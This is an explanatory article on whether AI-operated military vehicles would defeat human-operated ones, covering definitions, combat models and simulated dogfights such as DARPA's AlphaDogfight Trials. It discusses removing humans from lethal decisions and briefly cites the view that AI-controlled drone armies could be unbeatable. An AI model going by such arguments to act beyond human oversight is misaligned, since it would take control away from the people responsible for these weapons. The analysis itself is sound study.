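# Would AI-operated aircraft, ships and drones defeat human-operated ones?

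## What the claim says and what would test it

People operate most of the world's military aircraft, ships and drones, either from aboard or remotely over a radio, satellite or fibre-optic link. A remotely operated vehicle is uncrewed but still human-operated. In an AI-operated vehicle, software chooses the manoeuvres, with or without a person supervising. The United States has flown a modified F-16 fighter this way, warships have carried automatic defences against missiles for decades, and some drones in the war in Ukraine now leave part of the flying to onboard software. These developments have led to the strong claim that human-operated planes, ships and drones would be defenceless against the same machines run by AI.

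Few proponents put it in exactly those words. The differences between their wordings matter, because each wording needs different evidence.

### How proponents put it

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, came closest to making the claim officially when he told a defence conference in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. A human "in the loop" has to start or approve each action. Kendall accepted that a person might watch the software at work, but he thought anyone who tried to intervene would lose, because software acts so much faster than people do. By July 2026, out of office, he was making a milder claim. He had ridden in an F-16 that software flew against an experienced pilot in another aircraft, and in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) he called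 the software "already as good as our best pilots at this at least". He expected it to beat a pilot who was tired or inexperienced.

Other articles make stronger claims. Asia Times, discussing a 2020 simulation in which software fought a human pilot in virtual F-16s, concluded that an AI-piloted fighter "can decimate a manned fighter fleet" with only a few rounds of ammunition, which is almost the literal claim. The article adds that AI-piloted aircraft can fly faster and manoeuvre quicker because human limits do not bind them, but that argument no longer compares pilots in the same aircraft. An article in Small Wars Journal imagines a war between militaries that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It predicts that the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces "shattered". Because both sides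 have AI, the article is comparing two ways of supervising it.

Elon Musk's version of the claim is the best known, but it compares two human-operated aircraft. In 2020 he wrote that the F-35, the main American stealth fighter, "would have no chance" against a drone. The War Zone's *Elon Musk Says Era Of Fighter Jet Is Over* quotes him describing that drone as "remote controlled by a human", with software assisting its manoeuvres. In November 2024 Musk mocked the people who still build crewed jets, and Fortune reported the Defense Department's reply that its aircraft perform very well against the threats for which it bought them.

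Writers on the risks of advanced AI consider a larger contest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that millions or billions of fully automated armed drones "could be an unbeatable army" if controlled by "powerful AI", his term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. A related argument is that AIs only about as capable as people might still defeat humanity, because they could run in enormous numbers and accumulate enough resources to outmatch everyone else. Neither argument includes the claim that an AI-operated machine always beats an identical human-operated one. Amodei's army would win through its size, better drones, faster factories and coordination. His argument would be only slightly weaker if each drone flew no better than a good human pilot.

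### Four versions of the claim

Four separate ideas run together in these statements:

- (a) the same vehicle with a different operator, for example two identical F-16s, one with a pilot and one with software in control;
- (b) a vehicle that engineers have redesigned because nobody is aboard;
- (c) many more vehicles, because trained operators no longer limit the number;
- (d) better weapons, which AI has designed.

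Taken literally, the claim is that an AI would defeat a human operating the same type of vehicle. Much of the evidence people offer for it instead concerns redesigned vehicles, greater numbers or better weapons.

A fighter redesigned to fly without a pilot on board needs no ejection seat or oxygen supply, and it can turn harder than a human body can stand. TechCentral mentions estimates that pilots reduce an aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and hold high speed by as much as 80%, but concedes that the figure is open to dispute. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, gives the example of Anjian, or Dark Sword, a Chinese project for a supersonic combat aircraft whose turns would kill a pilot (Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*). These gains come from having no pilot on board, so a remotely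 piloted aircraft could use the same airframe and share them. But a remote pilot depends on a link that an enemy can jam, so in a war with heavy jamming, software may be the only operator able to use the redesigned aircraft. Testing a remote pilot with the same airframe, first with a clear link and then with a jammed one, would show how much of the advantage belongs to the software.

Numbers raise a similar difficulty. *War at hyperspeed*, in The Economist, notes that uncrewed vehicles are likely to be smaller and cheaper because they do not have to protect anyone inside, so a military can field more of them. Autonomy increases the numbers further by freeing operators. Sharkey points out that one person can launch a swarm of hundreds or even thousands of armed drones. But large salvos can succeed with very little software. In September 2019 an attack with 18 drones and seven cruise missiles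 got through Saudi Arabia's air defences and halved the country's crude oil output. Sharkey judges that the drones probably flew to coordinates that someone had entered beforehand. If so, no one was steering them, but they were hardly AI-operated either, because the software had no choices to make.

AI might make large numbers of drones more effective by coordinating them. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Ukraine's front lines have tens of thousands of drones, but that they mostly fly under remote control and do not cooperate. He expects 10,000 drones that work together to be a very different weapon from 10,000 that act separately. A fair test of that difference would give both sides the same budget, let one side spend part of it on human operators, and see which side wins.

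Amodei suggests that research by powerful AI could make one country's drones far superior to another's, harder to disrupt electronically and quicker to build. A human pilot could also fly such a drone. Unless a weapon only works at speeds beyond human control, its quality is a reason to use AI in weapons research but doesn't settle whether a human or an AI should operate it.

Even tests and demonstrations with real pilots mix these versions of the claim. Forces News' *Digital dogfight* asks whether an experienced pilot in an F-35 would beat an uncrewed aircraft controlled by an AI with a few weeks' training. Stew Campbell, a retired Royal Air Force officer who helps to test such a system for the European manufacturer Helsing, hopes that in five or ten years human pilots will be unable to "compete on the same playing field". The aircraft in that question differ, so the match would not compare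 the pilots alone. A Chinese experiment came closer to the literal claim by setting two small uncrewed aircraft against each other, one controlled by software and the other by a pilot on the ground. The researchers announced that "AI will soon be the king of the sky" (South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*). Their paper, as quoted in Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, makes the narrower claim that autonomous aircraft can "completely outperform humans in terms of reaction speed". Winning also depends on other things.

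Which version is true matters a great deal for deciding what to buy. If the advantage comes from having no crew on board, low prices or good missiles, a military can have all of these and still keep people in control of the vehicles. If it comes from the software's control of the vehicle, a military can match it only by handing over control as well, and Kendall's "you will lose" becomes an argument for doing so.

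### Degrees of autonomy

"AI-operated" covers a range, and two questions help to place a system within it: who steers, and who picks the target.

Under remote control, a person does both. Most of the drones over Ukraine's front lines work this way. The pilot watches a video feed, flies the drone to the target and hits it. If jamming breaks the link, the attack usually fails.

With terminal guidance, a person flies the drone most of the way, chooses a target and marks it, and software steers the last stretch. Some small attack drones in Ukraine now have this feature. Its main attraction is that the drone no longer needs its link to the operator during the final approach, where jamming tends to be worst.

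In supervised operation, software finds, tracks and shoots at targets by itself after a person switches it on, and the person can stop it. One example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which fires at incoming missiles. Patriot and Aegis, the main American air-defence systems on land and at sea, also have fully automated modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to react to (Breaking Defense, 2024).

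A fully autonomous weapon operates without a human supervisor. Israel's Harpy is a drone with an explosive charge that cruises over an area searching for radar signals, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and dives on the hostile radar. Sharkey places it on the borderline between automatic defences and fully autonomous weapons, but it seems to fit the American definition of 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. That definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement.

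The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American categories depend mainly on the human operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, and that no agreed international definition exists. The claim about planes, ships and drones is at least as much about steering. A fighter that flies itself in a dogfight but needs a person's consent to shoot is AI-operated in the sense that matters here, yet it falls outside the 2012 definition. It also has a human in the loop in Kendall's terms, so his warning would apply to it.

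Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, so a news report of an "autonomous" drone's success may concern any of the three. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is set by a 2012 directive, reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense notes that, contrary to a common belief, American policy has never required a human in the loop for the use of lethal force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US military had already acknowledged in an April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine that the speed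 of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that for now a human remains in the loop for every critical decision. Official planning therefore now includes the speed argument, but planners' expectations are weak evidence about who would win.

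### What "defenceless" would mean

A side that loses more often than its opponent is at a disadvantage, but it is defenceless only if it has no remedy. The exchange ratio, which is the human-operated side's losses divided by the AI-operated side's losses, can express this difference. A ratio of 1 means an even fight.

If the exchange ratio stays at 3 throughout the battle, 40 human-operated aircraft can destroy 10 AI-operated ones while losing 30. At a ratio of 100, the human side would need more than a thousand aircraft to beat the same ten. In general, the human side wins if it outnumbers its enemy by more than the exchange ratio, and it cannot win if the ratio exceeds any numerical advantage it could afford. Real exchange ratios change with the numbers on each side, so these sums only illustrate the idea. Price also affects whether the human side can afford enough aircraft. If each AI-operated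 aircraft costs a fifth as much as a human-operated one, a ratio of 3 in aircraft becomes 15 in money, but the extra factor of five comes from the price of the aircraft, not the quality of the operator.

The ratio also has to hold when the losing side changes tactics. A force that loses every close-range gun fight can try to avoid gun fights and instead shoot from beyond visual range, jam, put out decoys, or bomb the enemy's aircraft on the ground. A lopsided score in one form of combat therefore supports "defenceless" only if the losing side cannot switch to another form. This standard is demanding because "defenceless" is a strong claim. Even a ratio of 1.5 could decide a long war, but it would not make the losing side defenceless. Kendall's judgement of 2026 implies a ratio of about 1 against the best pilots.

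### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the literal claim needs equal hardware, equal information, realistic weapons, repeated trials, an opponent free to adapt, and published results.

Equal hardware is the easiest condition to check, and equal information is harder. A simulator contains the exact position, speed and heading of every aircraft, and it can pass these numbers straight to the software while the human has to search for the enemy on a screen. A pilot on the ground, as in the Chinese experiment, sees only what the link delivers, and sees it late, so the operators may have unequal information even when their aircraft match. Unequal tests still have some use if we keep track of which side they favour. A loss by software that had perfect information is strong evidence against the claim, while a win under the same conditions is much weaker evidence for it.

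Weapons matter because a small change in the rules about what counts as a kill can reverse a result. Asia Times reports that the software in the 2020 contest scored gun kills from "seemingly impossible angles". Whether such shots would bring down a real aircraft depends on how realistically the simulation treats aim, range and damage. Coffee or Die reported that Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the event for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, credited the software with "superhuman aiming ability" but also called the contest "a far cry" from flying a real F-16.

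The software won that contest 5–0, but five fights are too few to show that it would win nearly every time. Let *p* be its chance of winning a single fight, and suppose that the fights are independent and never end in a draw. The probability of five straight wins is then *p*⁵, which is below 5% only when *p* is less than about 0.55. At the usual 95% confidence level, a 5–0 score is therefore consistent with a win rate as low as 55%, or an exchange ratio, *p*/(1 − *p*), of about 1.2. To show a ratio of 99 with the same confidence, the software would have to win about 300 fights without a loss. It would also have to win them against many pilots, because the result of five fights against one pilot depends on that pilot as much as on the software.

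Letting the opponent adapt freely may be the hardest condition to meet. Scharre warns that a military cannot learn from good test results "what the enemy is going to do". Sharkey writes that an enemy might use decoys or false satellite-navigation signals, and he recalls that researchers have misled self-driving cars with a few dots or lines on a road sign. A good test would give the human side time to study its losses and return with new tactics, and would then let the developers retrain the software. The human side should not see the code, because every military would keep its combat software secret, as Sharkey notes. It would have to find the software's weaknesses by fighting, as in a war.

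Publishing the results ought to be the simplest requirement. In April 2024 DARPA confirmed that the modified F-16, the X-62A, had flown against a human pilot in a practice dogfight the year before. The military did not say which aircraft won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. Kendall, who praised the software, had flown as a passenger and had championed the programme. Helsing, which claims that an AI pilot learns as much in a week as a human does in a century, sells the technology. Either may be right, but outsiders cannot calculate an exchange ratio from such statements without scores, rules and a count of the trials.

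## What speed and the absence of a crew are worth in theory

Kendall's warning rests on speed, and the case for redesigned aircraft rests largely on tighter turns. We can roughly estimate what each is worth without secret test scores, using some arithmetic and two old models of combat, but the estimates depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real fights.

### Boyd's decision loop

Most arguments that the faster side wins go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 Sabre fighters in the Korean War. In the 1970s Boyd described combat as a cycle of four steps. A pilot observes the enemy, orients himself, decides what to do and acts, and then has to observe again because the action has changed the situation. Militaries call this the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, such as recognizing that the aircraft ahead is hostile and too slow to climb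 away. A pilot who completes the loop faster acts on current information while his opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the slower side to a chess player allowed one move for every two of his opponent's.

Boyd came to the idea partly through aircraft design. He wanted fighters that could lose energy (speed and height) as quickly as they gained it. He then generalised this in a briefing, quoted in *Fast transients* (2010), which said that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries". If tempo were the whole theory, software would have an enormous advantage, because a computer can run a simple loop many times a second.

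Boyd's mature theory was more complicated. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, complains that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Raska (2025) writes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that Boyd cared most about orientation, which depends on experience, culture and learning, and thought the real advantage came from disrupting the opponent's orientation. Price (2023) quotes his aim to "enmesh adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion". By that reasoning, a slower pilot could beat faster software if he got it to misread the fight. The software could also confuse the pilot by changing the situation faster than he can follow.

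Boyd's best-known evidence came from Korea, where the US Air Force claimed ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre it lost. The two aircraft were about equal on paper, so Boyd credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let its pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let them switch manoeuvres faster. But Robinson shows that later historians have put the ratio lower, at 8.2, about 5.8, or between 1.1 and 1.5 to one. Quick decisions in a dogfight also don't explain all the MiG losses. Sabres caught many MiGs taking off or landing, and others crashed because of a design fault that could throw them into a spin at very high speed.

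Robinson cites a more useful estimate that separates the Sabres' opponents. The Sabres destroyed only 1.4 MiGs for each loss against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine against all other MiG units. The aircraft types were the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from training and experience, though the growing number of Sabres late in the war may also have helped. Korea is fairly good evidence that the operator can matter a great deal, though poor evidence that speed wins.

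### The battlefield singularity

Some military writers expect combat to become too fast for people to take part in its decisions, a point they call a battlefield singularity. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Command College, who predicted that the human brain would be unable to keep up with the pace of combat, so people would have to leave most decisions to machines. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar idea "hyperwar".

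Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found the same expectation among several Chinese military thinkers. They expect people to stay "on the loop", keeping final authority but taking no part in individual combat decisions. Kania reports that the program AlphaGo's 2016 defeat of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, shaped Chinese thinking about military AI more than any war did and led to high-level military seminars. Go is a weak model for a battle because its rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. Some of the Chinese writers also warned that AI is not "all powerful".

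Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect decisions to pile up faster than human commanders can make them, and commanders would then take risky shortcuts. Suppose a supervisor needs 30 seconds to approve an attack, and ten drones each ask for approval once a minute. The supervisor clears two requests a minute, so the backlog grows by eight. He can approve attacks without checking them, let targets escape or leave the decision to the drones.

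Scharre thinks AI could also coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles without the layers of command that human forces need. He points out that armies split into squads, platoons and companies because one commander cannot direct a hundred subordinates at once, and that few team sports put more than about a dozen players on each side. Better coordination would help a large force far more than a single aircraft.

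White (2026), also of the US Army War College, believes part of the change has already happened. He describes "predict-act" systems, in which software forecasts where a target will be and fires as soon as its confidence passes a threshold that a person set in advance. His examples include the Phalanx gun and Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance. Both do a narrow job in the last seconds of an attack, which is very different from a battle that no commander can follow. Scharre considers the singularity unlikely in the near or medium term, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that he expected such a shift to take decades.

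In the same interview Scharre recalled a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, about how America would respond to enemy machines if "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Speed is worth having if accuracy does not fall in proportion. Suppose a human commander makes one decision a minute and gets 90% of them right, while a machine makes three a minute and gets 30% right. Each makes 0.9 good decisions a minute, but the machine also makes 2.1 bad ones, compared with the human's 0.1. Bad decisions waste missiles or get friendly aircraft hit.

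### Reflexes and judgement

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a pattern appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 without equipment delays. A pilot's task is harder than pressing a button, so 0.25 seconds is a reasonable figure for a fast human reaction. A program that updates its commands 50 times a second might react in 0.02 seconds.

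Two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres per second, close at 600 metres per second. They get 150 metres closer while the pilot reacts and 12 metres closer while the software does. If they start 50 kilometres apart, they meet in 83 seconds, so the 0.23 seconds the software saves is about 0.3% of the time available.

At close range the same saving can decide whether a shot hits. Cannon shells take roughly 0.25 seconds to reach an enemy 250 metres ahead. Suddenly turning at 9 g subjects the enemy aircraft and its pilot to nine times the force of gravity. If the attacking pilot needs another 0.25 seconds to notice the turn, shells he fires just before he notices arrive when the target is about 11 metres off its old line. With the software's reaction time, the error is about 3 metres. An F-16 is about 10 metres across, so the pilot would probably miss and the software might hit.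 Real aircraft take time to build up such a turn, which shrinks both errors, but quick reflexes clearly help in a gun fight.

They account for very little of the time a surprised pilot needs. *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, puts the time from first seeing another aircraft to moving out of its path at 12.5 seconds. Seeing the object takes 0.1 seconds, recognising it as an aircraft 1.0, realising that the two are on a collision course 5.0, choosing which way to turn 4.0, and moving the controls 0.4. The aircraft then takes 2.0 seconds to respond.

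Software that did all the seeing, recognising and choosing instantly would save up to 10.5 seconds, in which the two jets would cover 6.3 kilometres, far more than 138 metres. This is an upper limit because the figures come from US Navy data on pilots who met a possible collision, and a fighter pilot who expects an enemy and has him on radar should need less time. Software also might not judge correctly instantly, since deciding whether an unknown aircraft is hostile is harder than recognising a clear collision course.

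Software can also help pilots without replacing them. The FAA notes that eyes need one or two seconds to refocus from the instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away, and can identify objects only within a cone of about 10 to 15 degrees. White describes how the F-35 combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture and projects it onto the pilot's visor. A human-operated fighter can recover some of the lost seconds this way, which reduces the advantage of AI control.

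Controlling an aircraft through a geostationary satellite adds at least 0.48 seconds to a remote pilot's reaction. These satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to one and back down. The video makes that trip to reach the pilot, and the command makes it again to reach the aircraft.

| Operator | Delay before the controls move | Distance two jets close at 600 m/s |
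|---|---|---|
| Software aboard | 0.02 s | 12 m |
| Pilot aboard, reflex only | 0.25 s | 150 m |
| Remote pilot by satellite, reflex only | at least 0.73 s | about 440 m |
| Surprised pilot aboard, judgement included | 10.5 s | 6.3 km |

A direct radio or fibre-optic link is far quicker. Over 20 kilometres the signal takes less than a thousandth of a second, and most of the delay comes from processing the video. In either case the delay arises because the operator is at a distance, so a pilot in the cockpit would avoid it. TechCentral observes that the threat of jamming may push designers either towards keeping a pilot on board or towards autonomy. Neither option depends on a link to a remote operator.

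### How much harder an uncrewed aircraft can turn

In a level turn, an aircraft's wings have to hold it up and pull it sideways at the same time. If they produce lift of *n* times the aircraft's weight, one weight's worth goes to holding it up. By Pythagoras, √(*n*² − 1) times its weight is left to pull it round. Setting that sideways force equal to the force that circular motion requires gives the radius of the turn:

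*r* = *v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1))

Here *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 250 m/s the turn radius is about 712 metres at 9 g and 426 metres at 15 g. An aircraft takes 9.0 seconds to reverse direction at 9 g and 5.4 seconds at 15 g. The difference of 3.6 seconds is more than 15 times what the software saves by reacting faster.

Existing fighters could not use most of this gain, because engineers designed them for roughly 9 g, about what a trained pilot can withstand for a short time. Software could fly an F-16 at that limit without tiring or blacking out, but the drag of a hard turn would still slow the aircraft. Turning at 15 g would risk damaging the wings, so the tighter circle would require a new airframe.

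A pilot can also tighten a turn by slowing down. At 9 g, an aircraft flying at 193 m/s turns with the same 426-metre radius as the one pulling 15 g. The older aircraft can therefore sometimes match the turn, but it then has less speed with which to climb, chase or escape, so 15 g is still an advantage.

These advantages matter only when aircraft fight close enough for turning to decide the result. Erich Hartmann, the most successful fighter pilot of the Second World War, tried to avoid such fights. Robinson recounts in *OODA Loop or Coffee Break* that Hartmann regarded dogfighting as defensive and said there was "not too much dogfighting for us". A pilot who shoots from behind before the enemy has noticed him doesn't need quick reflexes or a tight turn.

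### What numbers are worth

A side with inferior vehicles can compensate by fielding more of them. In the 1910s the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many more it needs under simple conditions. Let *H* be the number of human-operated vehicles still fighting and *M* the number of AI-operated ones. Each human-operated vehicle destroys enemies at the rate *h*, and each AI-operated vehicle at the rate *m*. Then

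d*H*/d*t* = −*mM* and d*M*/d*t* = −*hH*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *hH* d*H* = *mM* d*M*. Integrating both sides shows that *hH*² − *mM*² stays constant throughout the battle. The human side therefore wins if *hH*² is greater than *mM*² at the start, a result known as Lanchester's square law. The number of vehicles is squared because each extra vehicle adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target to divide its fire among.

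If each AI-operated vehicle is three times as effective as a human-operated one, *m* = 3*h*, and the human side needs √3, or about 1.73, times the numbers to break even. Against ten AI-operated aircraft, 18 human-operated ones should win narrowly, and 20 should win with √(20² − 3 × 10²) = 10 left. With 20, each side loses ten aircraft, so the exchange ratio is 1 even though each AI-operated aircraft is three times as effective.

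Larger forces do better still. The force of 40 that would lose 30 aircraft at a fixed exchange ratio of 3 loses only about four under the square law. Even a hundredfold advantage per vehicle could be matched with ten times the numbers. Against ten aircraft, that means 100, which is still expensive but far fewer than the 1,000 needed at a fixed ratio of 100.

The square law also makes low prices very valuable. TechCentral mentions a 2011 study which found that a surveillance drone cost roughly half as much over its life as a comparable piloted aircraft. If that held for combat aircraft, a military could field twice as many for the same money. Doubling the number is worth as much as making each aircraft four times as effective, more than the threefold advantage assumed for the software. A remotely piloted force could also save this money, although it would still have to train and pay its pilots.

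Lanchester's result holds only under strict conditions. Every vehicle can find and reach every enemy, and it moves to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. The rates of destruction stay the same, and neither side retreats, hides, runs out of ammunition or gets reinforcements. If the battle instead breaks up into one-on-one duels, extra vehicles have to wait to fight, and a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The human side then needs three times as many vehicles to match a threefold advantage in the rate of destruction.

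Coordination might decide which of these cases applies. If AI-operated drones share targets well while only half of the human-operated ones can find something to shoot at, the human side's rate *h* halves, and that side now needs √6, or about 2.45, times as many drones. Scharre's argument about swarms therefore matters even if the software flies no better than a person.

### Missile battles between ships

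Ships that fight with missiles do not wear each other down gradually. They fire groups of missiles, called salvos, and one salvo can finish the battle. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, described this with a short equation. If *A* ships each fire *a* accurate missiles at *B* ships, each of which can stop *b* missiles and survives until it has taken *w* hits, then

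ships lost = (*aA* − *bB*) / *w*.

The number of ships lost cannot fall below zero or exceed the number present. Suppose four ships fire four missiles each at four ships that can each stop three. The defenders stop 12 of the 16, so four get through. If two hits put a ship out of action, the defenders lose two ships. If each defender stops four missiles, they lose none, and if each stops only two, they lose all four.

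A small improvement can therefore decide a battle. Suppose two evenly matched fleets of four ships fire at the same moment, but AI raises the number of missiles each ship in one fleet can stop from three to four. The human-operated fleet loses two ships in the first exchange and the AI-operated fleet loses none. In the second exchange, the two surviving ships fire eight missiles, and the AI-operated fleet stops them all. The AI-operated fleet fires 16 and the survivors stop six, leaving ten hits, which is more than enough to sink both.

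An equally small change may remedy the disadvantage. If the human-operated ships carry six missiles each for the first exchange, they fire 24. Eight get past the improved defences and put all four enemy ships out of action, while the human-operated fleet still loses only two. However, a navy would need to learn of its disadvantage before the war to have time to buy more launchers.

Hughes's equation treats averages as certainties, but in practice a ship that stops an average of four missiles would sometimes let a few through. The equation also assumes that the missiles arrive together and spread evenly over the targets, and that the defenders never waste two shots on the same missile. Better missile defence would not require an AI-operated ship, since crewed warships already carry automatic defences. A navy could improve those and leave a captain in charge of the rest of the ship.

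### What software cannot hurry

Faster decisions help only as much as they shorten the whole attack. If an attack takes ten minutes from detection to impact and people spend two of those minutes deliberating, removing the deliberation raises the number of attacks from six an hour to seven and a half, a gain of 25%. Under Lanchester's square law, the slower side could offset that gain with about 12% more vehicles. If people spent eight of the ten minutes deliberating, removing the deliberation would make attacks five times as frequent, so the value of speed depends heavily on the kind of fight.

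Machinery and physics account for much of the remaining time. A radar that sweeps the sky every four seconds gives a new position every four seconds, whether a person or a program reads it. A missile averaging 1,000 m/s needs 50 seconds to fly 50 kilometres. A jet that is short of fuel has to fly to a tanker or airfield, and the trip takes just as long if its operator thinks faster. Weapons also fail. In Vietnam the American radar-guided Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12% of the time, according to Raska, so about nine shots in ten would have been wasted even if the pilots had fired without delay.

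Identifying a target can take longer than any of this. If a distant radar contact could be a fighter or an airliner, the operator may have to wait for another sensor or fly closer, and a faster processor doesn't supply the missing information. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that pressing for rapid action can worsen the effects of poor observation. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, by Murray, Annett and Giordano, likewise treats speed as one part of good military decisions, alongside accurate information and the ability to analyse it.

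How a force uses its equipment can matter more than any of these technical limits. The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued this in *Military Power* (2004), where he called such use "force employment". In one of his cases, Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. But they attacked in dense masses against a deep, well-hidden defence and lost many tanks for a limited advance. Biddle attributed the one-sided American victory over Iraq in 1991 to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes. Badly prepared positions exposed Iraqi forces to weapons that a more skilful army could partly have avoided.

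AI control might likewise be devastating against pilots who fly straight into the fights it handles best, but much less effective against those who avoid them. Training helps pilots learn to avoid such fights. Raska notes that the US Navy's Top Gun programme, which began in 1969, dramatically improved its pilots' performance in air combat over Vietnam. The side with the software also has to learn how best to use it. Scharre told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, this matters more than getting the technology first or even having the best version.

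However, Biddle's evidence comes from land battles, where soldiers can hide behind hills, woods and buildings. Aircraft at high altitude and ships on the open sea have much less cover, so a better machine or operator may matter more there than it did in Normandy.

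## Simulated air combat between AI agents and pilots

Simulators are the easiest place to test whether AI would defeat human pilots in identical aircraft, because the two can fight repeatedly without anyone dying. Software has beaten skilled pilots in simulators since at least 2015, but the rules of the simulated fights explain part of its success.

### ALPHA

Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, had flown against computer opponents in simulators since the early 1980s and thought an experienced pilot could usually beat them. In October 2015 he flew simulated combat against ALPHA, a program by Nick Ernest, a recent University of Cincinnati graduate. Lee never scored a kill, and ALPHA shot him down every time, according to the university's announcement of the result, *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016).

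ALPHA used fuzzy logic, which applies if-then rules to loose categories such as "close" and "far". Its developers divided air combat into many small decisions, such as when to fire and how to evade, and gave each its own rules. They then generated random versions of the program, tested them in simulated fights, and combined the most successful to make the next generation. The training ran on a $500 PC, and the finished program could revise the plans of four fighters in less than a millisecond.

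ALPHA also beat other experts when its aircraft had worse speed, turning, missiles and sensors than theirs. This may be stronger evidence than a win on equal terms, because the software had to make up for the worse aircraft. But Reilly gives no scores and doesn't explain how much ALPHA knew about its opponent's position. Ernest wanted more realistic models of aerodynamics and sensors. Lee had supplied tactical advice for the program, so he wasn't an independent judge of it.

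### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran a much better documented contest in 2019 and 2020. It was preparing a programme, Air Combat Evolution, to put AI agents in real aircraft, and first wanted to know whether the agents could learn to dogfight at all. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes both in detail. DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest had four people, and all had less than a year to prepare, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

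In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought programs that APL had written. The simplest program, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The best program had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Many of the teams' agents could barely fly at the first trial, but by the second, the best agents were making moves that looked to pilots like basic fighter manoeuvres. The teams' agents first fought each other in a practice event in May 2020.

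The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the eight agents fought APL's programs, and on the second they all fought one another. The top four went on to a knockout tournament with 20 fights per match. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2, and Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final.

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an Air Force pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He was a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course for the F-16 and had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. Neither side had an advantage at the start of each fight. Falco won all five fights, and the match took about ten minutes.

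*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. The paper doesn't name the pilot, who may also have been Banger.

### How the agents learned

Heron and Lockheed both used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with more or less random actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. The simulator ran faster than real time, so an agent could complete years of simulated flying in weeks.

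The simulator gave the agents the position, velocity, orientation, rotation and remaining "health" of both aircraft, without any sensor errors. An agent could set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle up to 50 times a second.

The basic reward was for damaging the opponent. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within one degree of its opponent at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

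(3000 − *d*) / 2500.

A second of accurate aim did four times as much damage from 1,000 feet away as from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. A fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

An untrained agent rarely points at its opponent by accident, so it would learn very slowly from this reward alone. Lockheed's engineers added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent, pointing towards it and closing the distance. They also added penalties for entering the opponent's line of fire, flying too low or getting so close that the agent might overshoot. They used different mixtures of these rewards to train one program to stay behind the opponent and two to shoot from any direction, one boldly and the other cautiously. A fourth program chose among the three ten times a second.

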